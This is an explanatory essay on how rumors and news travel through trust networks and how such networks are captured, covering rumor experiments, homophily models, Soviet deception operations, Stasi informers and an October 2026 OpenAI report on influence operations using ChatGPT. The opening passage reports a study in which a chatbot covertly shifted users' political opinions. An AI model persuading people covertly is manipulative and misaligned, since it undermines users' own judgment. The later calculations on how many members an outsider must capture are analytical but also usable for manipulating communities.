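Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, so its lasting effect is probably smaller than 21 points. They also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they expect even smaller covert effects on more divisive issues. But they deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and a company could train one to be more persuasive.

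These results make it unlikely that chatbots are converting whole networks. A greater concern is the few people who seek out long conversations about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis in which only about 0.5% of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. They expect the people who start such conversations to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are hardest to change. But these are also the people friends ask about politics, so changing one of their minds could matter more than changing an average person's. Neither experiment measured what participants later told their friends.

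### "Did you see it yourself?"

Carlson advises asking where a friend's information came from and whether the friend is adding opinions to it, according to Washington University in St. Louis. The most natural question is "Did you see it yourself?" That works well for a collapsed bridge or a riot, but the pharmacist would honestly answer yes. A better question is "Were you there, or did you see it on a screen?"

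A story heard in person is hard to trace because people who pass it on tend to leave out some of the people it came through. In *It happened to a friend of a friend*, Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020) asked participants to pass on rumors. Participants who heard a rumor from a friend who said "a friend told me" usually said that they had heard it from a friend, which removed one person from the chain. If everyone does this, a rumor can go through twenty people and still seem to come from someone two steps away.

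The sociologist Edgar Morin saw the same habit in the French town of Orléans in 1969, when a false rumor spread that Jewish shopkeepers were kidnapping young women from fitting rooms. People attributed the rumor to sources such as a cousin's wife who was a nurse and had supposedly treated a victim. Each new teller left out one of the people who had passed the story along, so the nurse always seemed to be someone the teller nearly knew.

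Listeners are more careful when the speaker mentions the extra link. Altay and colleagues asked 501 people to imagine a friend telling them about a rumor, such as a bear escaping from a zoo, and to rate from 1 to 7 how sure they were that it was true. The average was 4.1 when the friend had heard it from someone with a good source, such as a father who worked at the zoo, and 3.3 when there was one more person in between. In a smaller repeat of the study, the averages were 3.7 and 3.2. People were also more willing to share rumors with shorter chains and credible sources, so versions that leave people out have an advantage in spreading.

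Hearing a story from several people doesn't necessarily fix this. In Altay and colleagues' models, an impressive source such as the zookeeper's son tended to become "a friend" when each person heard the rumor only once, but could survive when people heard the rumor from several others. A close-knit group may therefore preserve a false source along with the false story.

Naming the source of a rumor helps listeners more than describing the source does. Altay and colleagues point out that accurate rumors tend to come with precise sources, such as "John told me that Mary was going to be sacked." Colleagues who know John can judge whether he would know, ask him if they have doubts, and blame him if he was wrong. This pattern doesn't prove that naming sources makes rumors accurate, since people with a real source find it easier to name one.

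At the depot, one of the drivers could ask the brother-in-law to call the pharmacist. She would say that she had seen a video, and the other two drivers would say the same. By comparing what they had seen, they would learn that all three accounts came from the same video, without needing any skill at spotting fakes. The drivers still wouldn't know whether the video was genuine, but they would know to ask about the candidate instead of the pharmacist. They could also ask a midwife whether anyone had mentioned a closure, though she couldn't say what the candidate had told donors in private.

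Longer chains are much harder to trace. If each person correctly remembers and names their source 80% of the time, a listener can trace a claim back through three people only about half the time. Altay and colleagues had participants pass rumors on without anyone questioning them, so their results don't show how well people remember a source when a friend asks. The drivers would have a better chance of tracing the source on Monday morning than a week later.

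Asking can also seem rude, because it suggests that the speaker is gullible or lying. Villagers in Odisha avoided asking even about banknotes for fear of what their neighbors would think. It would have been easier if the pharmacist had volunteered at lunch that she had seen it in a video and didn't know who made the video. Her brother-in-law might still have left that out on Monday, but he would have known the answer when a driver asked.

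## Do separate networks end up with the same facts?

Suppose the drivers at the bus depot trace the maternity-ward story to a video and stop repeating it. A choir across town has heard the same story, but no driver belongs to the choir, so the correction doesn't reach it. A month later, all the drivers think the ward is staying open and everyone in the choir thinks it is closing. The town has no shared knowledge about the ward, however carefully each group preserves its own version.

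Groups like these stay separate largely because of homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people. *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008) notes that researchers have documented homophily by race, age, religion, profession and other characteristics.

### Two groups of ten

In a simple example, two groups of ten people have been through a flood. Everyone knows everyone else in their own group, and a single friendship connects the two groups. The first group has heard that 100 houses are under water, and the second has heard 20. Once a day, each person replaces their estimate with the average of their own and those of everyone they know.

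On the first day only the two friends change their minds, to about 93 and 27. After that, each friend pulls their own group a little toward the other group, while the nine other members pull the friend back. After ten days, most members of the first group still believe about 94 and most of the second about 26. The gap takes 42 days to halve and about four months to shrink to ten houses. If all twenty people had known each other, they would have agreed on 60 after one day.

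Neither group would notice much wrong, because on any given day nine of its ten members believe the same number. But their agreement wouldn't make them right. If 100 houses had actually flooded, four months of conversation would have made the first group less accurate.

More friendships speed up agreement only if a larger share of them cross between groups. Golub and Jackson give the example of a woman with nine friends in her own group and one outside it. If she doubles her friends to eighteen and two, outsiders still supply only a tenth of the influence on her, so she moves toward them no faster. When there are many groups of equal size, the time that n people need to agree is roughly proportional to

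log(n) / log(1/h)

where h is the share of a person's friends who belong to the same group. Raising that share from 50% to 90% makes agreement take almost seven times as long, and raising it to 99% makes it take about 70 times as long. Golub and Jackson compared their predictions with friendships in more than eighty high schools and found a good fit, although they simulated the conversations.

Homophily does not slow news that people immediately tell everyone they know. In the same model, it changes who is close to whom but not the average number of links between two people, as long as the groups have some minimum of contact. A town could therefore learn of a flood within a day but disagree for months about how bad it was. Golub and Jackson point out that software for finding like-minded people could make such news travel faster and agreement take longer, because people would have more contacts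 but a larger share of them would be similar.

Some disagreements may never end. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) models people who form opinions one after another instead of continually revising them. The first few have too much influence on everyone who follows, and groups often end up disagreeing. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) models people who learn about a risky choice by watching others try it. Homophily, the tendency to keep to one's own group, can help a group whose members have many contacts and often take the risk, because they see plenty of results. But it harms a group whose members rarely take the risk, because they see too few results and all settle on the safe choice.

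### Whose mistakes last

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) examines when this kind of averaging leads a large population to the truth. In its model, people start with independent estimates that are right on average, even if many are far off. The errors then cancel out unless somebody's error keeps a fixed weight in the final result. The population therefore reaches the truth if and only if its most influential person's influence shrinks toward zero as the population grows.

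A person's influence depends on who pays attention to them and how influential those people are. If friendships are mutual and everyone weighs their friends equally, a person's influence is their share of all the connections in the network. One-sided attention can concentrate influence much more. Suppose everyone in a town gives a tenth of their attention to a radio host and spreads the rest evenly, while the host gives nine tenths of his attention to his own opinion. His first guess will make up half of the town's final belief, whatever the town's size. If he starts out 100 houses too high, the town will end up about 50 too high.

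A small group can do the same damage if everyone gives it some attention, even indirectly, which is one reason an outsider might want to control a broker. You can't tell whether this has happened from how quickly people agree. In the flood example, everyone had close to 5% of the influence, yet agreement took months, while a town that listened only to its radio host would agree almost at once.

Synthetic media most threatens the assumption about starting estimates. If thousands of people see the same fake aerial photograph of the flood, their first guesses will all be wrong in the same direction. Averaging those guesses won't reduce the shared error, even if nobody in town has outsized influence.

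### Pockets of rumor

Laboratory groups split into subgroups that believe different things. In *Rumor clustering, consensus, and polarization*, DiFonzo, Bourgeois and colleagues (2013) connected participants by computer in networks of 16 people, with 27 networks in one experiment and 33 in another. Participants discussed ambiguous situations, and each chose one of four rumors to explain what had happened. In one situation, a professor was found dead, and one of the rumors was that an angry student had killed him. Some networks consisted of tight clusters with links between them, while others resembled a street or connected people at random.

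Networks with more clustering produced more pockets of people who chose the same rumor. Participants also became more confident in their beliefs, especially when their neighbors agreed. When all their neighbors disagreed, their confidence grew less and they often changed their choice. The situations were ambiguous and the rumors unverified, so the experiments show how groups drift apart when nobody can find out the answer, but not that a cluster would hold on to its rumor after the coroner's report.

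*Network Structure Moderates Intergroup Differentiation Of Stereotyped Rumors* (DiFonzo, Suls and colleagues, 2014) pooled three experiments on rumors about rival groups, similar to the wedge-driving rumors of 1942. Of the 26 groups of 16 people, some combined eight Democrats with eight Republicans in the months before the 2008 US election, while others mixed women with men, or deaf with hearing people. Seating people among members of their own group led them to believe more flattering rumors about their own side and more hostile ones about the other, but only in clustered networks. A person whose friends all vote the same way may therefore be less isolated than she looks if those friends don't all spend their time with each other.

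### Guessing calories and arguing about asylum

Discussion can make people more accurate when there is a right answer and their errors differ. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes an experiment in which Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola asked 1,360 people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the candies in a jar. Some were in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of contacts, others were in networks of 40 where one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than the rest, and a control group worked alone. Everyone guessed three times, and those in networks saw the average of their contacts' guesses between rounds.

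In the equal networks, the average person's error fell by 23%. The error of the group's average guess also fell, by 10%, even though the guesses had become much more alike. People working alone improved by only 3%, and their group average did not improve detectably. The likely explanation is that people who were further off changed their guesses more, while those who were nearly right kept theirs.

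The networks with a central person did not improve reliably. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when the central person's first guess pulled the group toward the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. These results fit Golub and Jackson's condition well. But participants saw only numbers, so charm or loudness could not sway them, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four such experiments with 2,885 participants and found that groups with concentrated influence did better than groups with equal influence when a few people had made extremely high guesses. For example, if nine people guess that 50 houses flooded and one guesses 5,000, the average is 545, but a group that defers to one member chosen at random has a 90% chance of following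 someone who said 50. Outside the laboratory, though, influential people aren't chosen at random, and someone planning to deceive a town would try to choose them.

Political talk among like-minded people can drive groups apart. Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, recruited 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in England in late 2021. Most joined groups of six to eight for half-hour video discussions of the government's plan for stricter asylum rules. Half of the 86 groups had supporters of only one party, and the rest were evenly mixed. Before the discussions, Conservatives rated their support for the plan at 7.8 out of 10 on average, and Labour supporters rated theirs at 2.2. Like-minded discussion widened that gap by well over one point compared with mixed discussion. It also made people favor their own party over the other more strongly,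 though Labour supporters accounted for most of that effect.

This doesn't contradict Becker's results. People guessing at candies make errors in both directions, while a group of Conservatives leans one way before anyone speaks. Hobolt and colleagues also measured support for a policy, which can't be correct or incorrect in the way a calorie count can, so the like-minded groups may have become more extreme without learning anything false. Part of the difference between like-minded and mixed groups may also come from mixed discussion bringing people's views closer together.

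### Bringing strangers together on purpose

Hobolt and colleagues cite other studies in which organizers encouraged participants to respect other opinions and keep an open mind, and even like-minded groups became less extreme after discussion. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies work in a similar way. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A citizens' assembly usually takes longer and ends with recommendations.

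Random selection brings together people whom homophily would normally keep apart. But Germann notes that such panels are small and that many of the people invited don't take part, so the members are unlikely to represent the population fully. They also tend to be more interested in politics than their neighbors. Still, in a large American example of mixed meetings that Hobolt and colleagues describe, voters from both parties discussed five major issues, and their differences on policy and their dislike of the other side both shrank. Every group was mixed, so the result doesn't separate the effect of mixing from the effects of the briefing and moderation.

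For shared knowledge, it matters even more whether people who didn't attend learn anything, and members can't tell many of them in person. If someone has 200 acquaintances in a country of five million, the chance that any of them sits on a 150-member assembly is about one in 170. In a town of 20,000 with a 50-member panel, the chance is about 39%, so word of mouth could reach a much larger share of people from a local panel than from a national one.

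Written statements reach more people. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, a process that began in Oregon, a small panel of randomly chosen voters studies a ballot measure and writes a short statement for everyone else. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) compiled 13 experiments on these statements. The experiments surveyed 67,120 people, 29,566 of whom saw a statement. Ársælsson and Gastil argue that such statements can improve policy knowledge across the electorate, even among people who tend to reason in favor of their own side. Critics suspect that some social groups benefit more than others, and the 13 experiments were meant to test this.

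The University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue* describes a field experiment in northern Finland. Residents who read a citizens' jury's statement on forest use gained factual knowledge, while a newspaper article about the jury had mixed effects on its readers' knowledge. The article may have lost some of the statement's substance, as Carlson's participants did when they summarized the news.

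In experiments like these, researchers hand people a statement, but many voters would never open the pamphlet. Van der Does and Jacquet (2023), in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, reviewed 60 studies of whether such panels have lasting effects on members or any effect on outsiders, and concluded that the evidence for most of these effects was still tentative. A panel's members also share a common source, the briefing they all read. If it contains a fabricated figure that the experts miss, even a very diverse panel may agree on it.

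### A different feed for everyone

People from different groups can at least compare accounts if they have seen some of the same things. In *Filter Babel*, Sarkar (2026) imagines a future in which they haven't. A woman named Maya wakes to a podcast made overnight for her alone and reads about a novelist AI invented to suit her taste. A colleague mentions a documentary about a disaster on Everest, and she can't tell whether it is the one she saw. In the evening she turns down a dinner invitation, partly because she has nothing to talk about that anyone else would have seen.

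Sarkar argues that people living like this would attach private meanings to ordinary words, and that AI translators between them would hide the misunderstandings. Falsehoods would also become harder to correct, because people need common evidence to argue over. For example, a neighbor who never saw a video can't dispute a false account of what it showed.

*Filter Babel* is a thought experiment with no data. Sarkar calls its main hypothesis "testable in principle" and suggests pairing people who have spent a long time with different personalized media. Researchers could then see whether the two people in a pair draw different conclusions from an AI-assisted conversation that both believe they understood. The research Sarkar cites supports smaller steps in the argument, such as the claim that writing with an opinionated language model shifts the writer's views. Sarkar also expects wars, pandemics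 and economic shocks to keep giving people common experiences, and thinks personalized AI tutors could make people better at judging evidence.

Hobolt and colleagues report that it is still unclear how common echo chambers are, though many people expected social media to seal users into them. This is a reason for caution about predicting that separate networks will end up with different facts. In-person networks also supply common reference points, since neighbors with completely different feeds still see the same river and send their children to the same school. They would lose much more of their common ground on national politics and foreign wars.

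Personalized fakes could also defeat comparing notes, one of the best checks a face-to-face group has. The drivers at the depot discovered that their three accounts had one origin because they had all seen the same clip. If a forger had sent one of them a video of the candidate at dinner, another a recorded phone call and the third a leaked memo, comparing notes would have made the story look better supported. The drivers would have had to find out who first posted each item to discover the common origin.

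## How can a trust network be captured?

The easiest way to capture an in-person trust network is usually to feed false material to its honest members. A forger can make the staff of a bus depot believe a false story by sending matching fakes to three drivers, without meeting anyone who works there. An outsider can also plant a member, coerce an existing one, or control a broker, meaning someone who connects otherwise separate groups and carries much of their news. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police used all four methods against the same community of exiles.

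### A resistance movement run by the police

By 1921 more than a million opponents of the Bolsheviks had left Russia, and many wanted to restore the monarchy. That November the secret police intercepted a letter from an exiled officer in Estonia to monarchist leaders in Berlin. It praised Alexander Yakushev, a Soviet transport official who privately shared their views. "He thinks just as we do," the exiles wrote, according to Macmillan's *The Trust*, an extract from a book by Thomas Rid.

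*The Trust* (Roth, 2025), an article in a journal for former intelligence officers, describes what happened next. Most accounts agree that the police coerced Yakushev into posing as the "foreign minister" of a monarchist underground code-named "the Trust." Historians still dispute whether the police invented this group or took over a real one. Its nominal chairman was a former tsarist general, Andrei Zayonchkovski, who accepted the role because the police threatened to execute his daughter.

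Yakushev told the exiles that Russia was freeing itself from within, and that terrorism or foreign intervention would only unite Russians behind the Bolsheviks. In 1923 the police sent him to Paris with General Potapov, who was on leave from the Red Army. Grand Duke Nikolai, the monarchists' leader there, had known Potapov in tsarist times.

The police also controlled the brokers. Messages to and from the Trust went through diplomatic couriers, including a press attaché at the Estonian embassy who worked for the police. People crossed the border at "windows," crossing points run by the police. An exile who wanted to check Yakushev's story with someone else in the Trust had to go through the same brokers.

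Other members, such as Maria Shults, the niece of an exiled general, sincerely believed in the Trust. In January 1925 she wrote enthusiastically about it to the British spy Sidney Reilly. That September he crossed the border by a secret route and never came back.

When Yakushev met three representatives of the exiled General Wrangel in 1922, one asked how such a large conspiracy could survive in a country full of police agents, and another thought the story sounded rehearsed. Only the third, a journalist named Vasily Shulgin, believed it.

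Nikolai Bunakov, who represented another exiled general in Helsinki, set aside his doubts after the Trust got his brother out of Russia. That should have made him more suspicious, because smuggling a man across the border, though it seems a demanding test, was easier for the police than for any real underground.

In December 1925 Shulgin entered Russia through a secret border crossing to look for his missing son. His hosts showed him a country that seemed to be recovering, and he agreed to write a book about it. To avoid endangering anyone, he let the Trust check the manuscript, which meant that police officers in Moscow edited it (Wraga, 1950, *The 'Trust'*). Shulgin could honestly tell readers that he had been there, but the police had chosen what he saw.

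The book came out in early 1927. In April a man who had posed as the Trust's financial head fled to Finland and said that the police had controlled it from the start. Shulgin had to publish a postscript admitting that the police had fooled him. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Trust Lives* argues that the exposure was Moscow's biggest victory, because it discredited everyone who had believed in the Trust and made others less willing to help.

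The evidence for all this is uneven. The man who exposed the Trust may still have been working for the police, and popular accounts borrow from a semi-fictional Soviet book of the 1960s. But Rid notes that a CIA study and a later account by Russia's foreign intelligence service overlap on many important details. The historian Richard Spence, whom Roth cites, concluded from the police chief's papers that the Trust never controlled the exiles as a whole. Roth thinks Spence underrates the Trust, because it delayed attacks on a weak regime. It could do that without convincing everyone. Two of Wrangel's three men doubted Yakushev, but the third believed him and wrote a book.

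### Each new issue, a new arrest

Fifty years later, in Case 24, the KGB used coercion to stop the network behind the *Chronicle of Current Events* from publishing. According to Time's *Soviet Union Crackdown on Dissent*, it rounded up scores of suspects to identify the editors, correspondents and typists. Its most important prisoners were Pyotr Yakir, a historian, and Viktor Krasin, both founding members of the Action Group, a human rights organization.

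On November 4, 1972, Yakir's daughter Irina visited him in prison while two investigators listened. He told her that each new issue of the Chronicle would lengthen his sentence and Krasin's and lead to new arrests, according to the Chronicle's own account, *Case 24 (part one)* (1972). The investigators added that those arrested would not necessarily have worked on the issue.

The KGB carried out the threat two months later by arresting Irina Belogorodskaya, an engineer. Her husband said an investigator had linked the arrest to the Chronicle's 27th issue, although the KGB knew she had not helped produce it. *Case 24 (part two)* (1973) reports that by spring investigators were using her testimony against her friends.

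A threat like this works best against people who care about each other. An editor might accept the risk of prison for himself but not for a friend who had done nothing. In *To readers of the “Chronicle”, December 1972* (1972), the editors said they had stopped publishing because of these threats. They resumed in May 1974 with an issue that contained material more than a year old.

The KGB also used personal ties to get testimony. Krasin spoke by telephone to his wife, Nadezhda Yemelkina, who was in exile in Siberia, and at his request she revealed where papers were hidden in the forest. A man named Markov had denied retyping the Chronicle, but admitted it when investigators brought him face to face with Yakir. Krasin also wrote a letter urging friends who were still free to testify about one another. Skill at detecting fakes would not have helped his wife, because the voice on the telephone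 was really Krasin's and she needed to know whether he was speaking freely.

The Chronicle names more than a dozen people who refused to testify or to confirm what Yakir and Krasin had said about them. This count may make the network look more resistant than it was, because people who refused had more reason to tell the editors about it. Even so, the KGB stopped the Chronicle for well over a year without getting most of the people it questioned to cooperate.

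*The Trial of Yakir & Krasin, Aug 1973* (1973) reports that investigators questioned over 200 people and filled 150 volumes. Both men pleaded guilty. Four days after the verdict, they repented at a press conference that Soviet television broadcast in part. Yakir called reports that the state locked up dissenters in psychiatric hospitals "libellous." The Action Group replied that both men had made false statements, but it could not do so on television. Yakir's history as a dissident made his denial more damaging than an official's, because viewers would expect him to defend the reports if they were true.

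### Friends who vouched for an investment

Fraudsters also exploit networks whose members trust each other. Investigators call this affinity fraud when the victims share a religion, an ethnic background or a profession. The fraudster may belong to the group, or may convince a respected member, who then sincerely recommends the fraudulent investment to others.

The Baptist Foundation of Arizona began as a genuine charity in 1948. It sold investments, largely to Southern Baptists, and was supposed to use the profits for church work. When Arizona property prices fell in the late 1980s, the foundation's managers hid the losses by selling overvalued property to companies controlled by insiders, and came to depend on new investors' money to pay earlier investors. By the time the foundation filed for bankruptcy in 1999, about 11,000 investors faced losses of more than $550 million. They later recovered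 much of it, partly through a $217 million settlement with the foundation's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

A cautious investor could have asked friends at church whether the foundation paid on time, and they would have truthfully said yes. But the foundation would have paid them on time whether it was sound or was using new investors' money to pay earlier ones, so their answers were almost no evidence of its honesty. Asking ten friends instead of one would not have helped, since none of them could see the accounts.

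### How many liars it takes

The majority-of-three model can give a rough idea of how many members an outsider has to capture. Without liars, a large group in that model preserves a fact as long as copying errors stay below one in six. The extension below adds liars and is this reference's own calculation, not a published result.

Let f be the share of members who always state the falsehood, q the share of honest members who have the fact right, and e the rate of copying errors. A listener gets the right answer from a randomly chosen person only if that person is honest, which has probability 1 − f, and the correct version comes through:

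r = (1 − f)[q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e]

An honest listener ends up right if at least two of three answers are right:

next q = 3r² − 2r³

Without copying errors, r is simply (1 − f)q. If accuracy settles at some level above zero, q must be the same from one round to the next. Setting the two equal and dividing by q gives

2(1 − f)³q² − 3(1 − f)²q + 1 = 0

This quadratic equation has a solution only if 9(1 − f)⁴ is at least 8(1 − f)³, so 1 − f must be at least 8/9. Once liars exceed one in nine, or about 11%, accuracy can settle only at zero. The same limit applies to copying errors that all go in one direction.

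Random copying errors lower the share of liars a network can withstand. At an error rate of 5%, the limit is about 7.4%, based on a numerical solution of the equations. The table shows the long-run share of honest members who have the fact right if everyone starts out right.

| Share of liars | No copying errors | 5% copying errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% |
| 5% | 99% | 94% |
| 7% | 98% | 87% |
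| 8% | 97% | 1% |
| 12% | 0% | 1% |

With 5% copying errors, one extra liar per hundred people takes the network from mostly right to almost entirely wrong. Measuring the network's accuracy early on would also give little warning of the collapse. With 8% liars, 79% of honest members are still right after twenty rounds, but the share falls below half in the 38th round and reaches about 1% by the 46th.

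These figures assume that people consult liars no more often than anyone else, because f is the share of conversations that reach a liar. If people consult captured members ten times as often as the average person, capturing 0.74% of the population is enough to reach the 7.4% limit. In a town of 10,000, an outsider would need to capture about 75 popular members instead of about 750 random ones. If one broker supplies all of a group's news from outside, capturing that broker is enough, because members who ask three friends will hear the broker's version three times.

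In the model, someone who sincerely believes a convincing fake video and can't be talked out of it has the same effect as a liar planted in the network. If a tenth of a town has seen the clip of the candidate for mayor and none of them will change their minds, they exceed the 7.4% limit without the forger recruiting anyone. In practice, many viewers would change their minds if their friends disagreed, so a tenth might not be enough.

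Asking five people instead of three raises the limit considerably, to about 16.5% without copying errors and 12.9% with an error rate of 5%. Unlike people in the model, who keep consulting liars, real people can also learn whom to distrust, as Caplow's soldiers did. But a planted member can earn trust by telling the truth for years before telling a single important lie.

### Too few to deceive, enough to silence

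In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84% of the population. That is far below 7.4%, so if they had all told the same lie and been no more popular than anyone else, their neighbors could have outvoted them. But their job was to listen, and it can take far fewer people to make conversation dangerous than to outvote the neighbors.

Suppose a woman wants to repeat a politically risky story, and informers are spread evenly through the population. If she tells two people, the chance that at least one is an informer is 1.7%. The chance rises to about 7% if she tells nine people, and to 57% if she tells the story at a meeting with 99 others. She might accept the first risk but not the others. One historian of the Stasi wrote that the mere knowledge of the Stasi's presence "served to atomize society" by preventing independent discussion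 except in the smallest groups.

News can't travel far in such conditions. If each person who hears a story tells an average of 0.8 others, it will reach five people, on average, before it dies out. This can happen without anyone planting a falsehood or arresting the tellers. Suspicion also makes claims harder to check, because an informer would also ask, "Who told you that?" The Chronicle's editors had warned readers not to trace its supply chain for this reason.

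Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, tested whether the damage outlasted the Stasi. They used its surviving files to calculate the share of each county's population that had actively spied for it between 1980 and 1988. The share averaged 0.38% and ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%. They then used a long-running survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990 and asked about trust in strangers in 2003 and 2008. They classified respondents by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they had since moved.

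The Stasi might have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state, which would make a simple comparison of counties misleading. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The Stasi's district offices set their own surveillance strategies, while the central government decided nearly everything else, so the amount of spying could change at a border where little else did. The researchers also predicted each county's informer density from the average for the rest of its district, which reduced the influence of conditions specific to that county.

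A typical county had about one informer for every 260 people, while a county with one standard deviation more informers had about one for every 190. The extra informers lowered trust in strangers by 0.098 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 46th. They also lowered a measure of reciprocal behavior, which helps predict whether people cooperate, by 0.183 standard deviations. People from the more heavily watched counties were 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they intended to vote, and they earned about €84 less a month.

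The effect on trust is small for any one person, but it was still detectable 13 to 18 years after reunification. The main doubt is whether the neighboring counties were alike. Lichter and colleagues found no significant link between informer density and measures from the 1920s and 1930s, such as voter turnout and unemployment, but that check used only 102 observations and could have missed moderate differences.

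The survey also measured trust in strangers rather than friends, and it didn't measure how accurately people passed on news. So it is stronger evidence that informers did lasting damage to trust than that they made East Germans worse informed. Trust in strangers still matters, though, because a network can't grow unless its members trust some people they don't yet know.

The Stasi rarely needed to coerce its informers. It chose them itself, generally turned away volunteers, and recruited people by appealing to their ideology or offering personal benefits. A citizen who looked for signs of fear or resentment in friends would have missed most informers.

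### A research center with an invented boss

In October 2026, OpenAI described a recent attempt to use honest people as cover, which it calls Operation Dark Clark, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. People in Russia set up a Social Research Center, which claimed to study Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They appear to have controlled it through a made-up person.

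The center hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know about the Russian connection. OpenAI believes they "conducted research tasks in good faith," and much of what the center published seems to have been their original work. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the operators' false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

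Suppose a friend asks one of these researchers whether the center is genuine. She can truthfully say that she works there, that it pays her and that nobody has told her what to conclude. If she vouches for the center on that basis, she will be sincere but mistaken, like the exiles who vouched for the Trust. She could learn more by asking to meet the person in charge and finding someone else who has known that person for years.

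The operators seem to have looked for other people's credibility wherever they could. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) reports that they impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events they could use for propaganda. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a separate Russian operation in which a front institute listed at least three Council experts who had never heard of it, a false claim that a phone call to any of them would have exposed.

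OpenAI could see what the operators typed into ChatGPT, but it had much less insight into what the local staff knew or told their friends. It said the campaigns closely resembled operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Chatbots can translate, write reports and forge documents, but the operators still hired people to do research on the ground. An outsider who wants to plant hundreds of members in a town's churches and workplaces also needs a real person for each one, but deceiving the people already there is becoming much easier.

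### Cells, old friends and spare channels

Underground groups often protect themselves by dividing into small cells whose members know little about anyone else, so a captured member can betray few people. Vera Chalidze, for example, couldn't have told interrogators who edited the Chronicle, because she didn't know.

Dividing a network into cells hides its members from the police but also from each other, which makes news slower and less accurate. If a town of 10,000 divides into cells of five, it needs at least 1,999 links to connect all 2,000 cells. With only that many, losing any one link splits the network in two. Everyone who connects two cells is a broker, and news passes between cells along a single path, without the cross-checking that corrects copying errors.

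Relying on people with a known history is good protection against planted strangers, because a fraudster can invent a career more easily than thirty years of neighbors who remember him. But it also means that newcomers can neither get news nor supply it, and the group loses witnesses to anything that happens outside its own circle. A long history also doesn't protect against coercion. Yakushev was a real monarchist and Yakir a real dissident before they were coerced into cooperating.

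Having several channels helps most against a captured broker. Suppose an outsider has a 5% chance of capturing any given channel. With three independent channels, the chance that all are captured is one in 8,000, so members would almost always have an honest account to compare with the false ones. But the chance that at least one is captured rises from 5% to 14%. That increase matters little to a town comparing news about a bridge, where one bad source among three does limited harm, but at an underground newspaper one captured channel can send everyone to prison.

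The channels also have to be independent of whoever is trying to control them. The exiles had couriers, border crossings and personal visits, but the same police force ran them all. The Chronicle was in a better position because the KGB couldn't arrest its publishers and broadcasters abroad. They could keep old issues in circulation during Case 24, although they couldn't replace the people who compiled new ones.

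Networks that don't face a secret police should usually accept the higher risk that one channel is bad. They can let members know each other, welcome newcomers and compare many accounts, which also gives news its widest reach. In May 1974, Tatyana Velikanova, Tatyana Khodorovich and Sergei Kovalyov, who had all refused to cooperate in Case 24, tried something similar in far worse conditions. They publicly took responsibility for distributing the Chronicle, which made it harder for the KGB to pretend that others were to blame. Kovalyov was arrested that December.

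## Can meeting in person make online information trustworthy?

If the researchers at the Russian-run center in Latin America had insisted on meeting their fictitious director, the operators would have had to send somebody. But a well-prepared actor might have fooled the researchers, and even a real director could have given them forged documents.

Meeting in person is good evidence of who someone is. It is also good evidence that several accounts belong to different people, because nobody can be in two places at once. It is much weaker evidence that what someone says is true, since honest people can be wrong and infiltrators also attend meetings. Since the 1990s, programmers have tried to extend the benefits of meeting to people who know each other only online.

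### Signing each other's keys

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991 to let people encrypt and sign messages. Each user has two linked keys, which are very long numbers. Charlie signs messages with his private key, which he keeps secret. Anyone with his public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. But anyone can make a key and label it "Charlie," so Alice needs to find out which key is his.

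Alice can do this by meeting Charlie, who brings his key's fingerprint, a code of 40 letters and digits that a program computes from the key. She confirms he is Charlie by recognizing him or checking his passport, and keeps a copy of the fingerprint. At home she downloads the key labeled "Charlie," computes its fingerprint with her own program, and compares it with her copy. If they match, she signs his key with her private key. A reader commenting on LWN's *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019) advises emailing the signature to the address on the key, which tests whether Charlie controls that address too.

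Someone who trusts Alice can now accept Charlie's key without meeting him. PGP users call this network of signatures a web of trust. GnuPG, a free alternative to PGP, traditionally accepts a key if the user has signed it herself, if one person whose checking she fully trusts has signed it, or if three people whose checking she partly trusts have signed it. The chain of signatures from her own key to the new one can be at most five steps long.

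Long paths are weak because each additional signer adds another chance of error. If each signer is right 95% of the time, a path through three signers is sound 86% of the time. Requiring three signatures on the same key helps a great deal if the signers are independent. If each would sign an impostor's key 20% of the time, all three would do so less than 1% of the time.

Alice's signature helps a stranger confirm that a message about a broken bridge came from Charlie, but not that the bridge is broken, because the signature isn't evidence of Charlie's honesty or judgment. When developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, argued about this, tglx (2011) objected to the idea that a web of signed keys had any value beyond "technically establishing the identity of a person."

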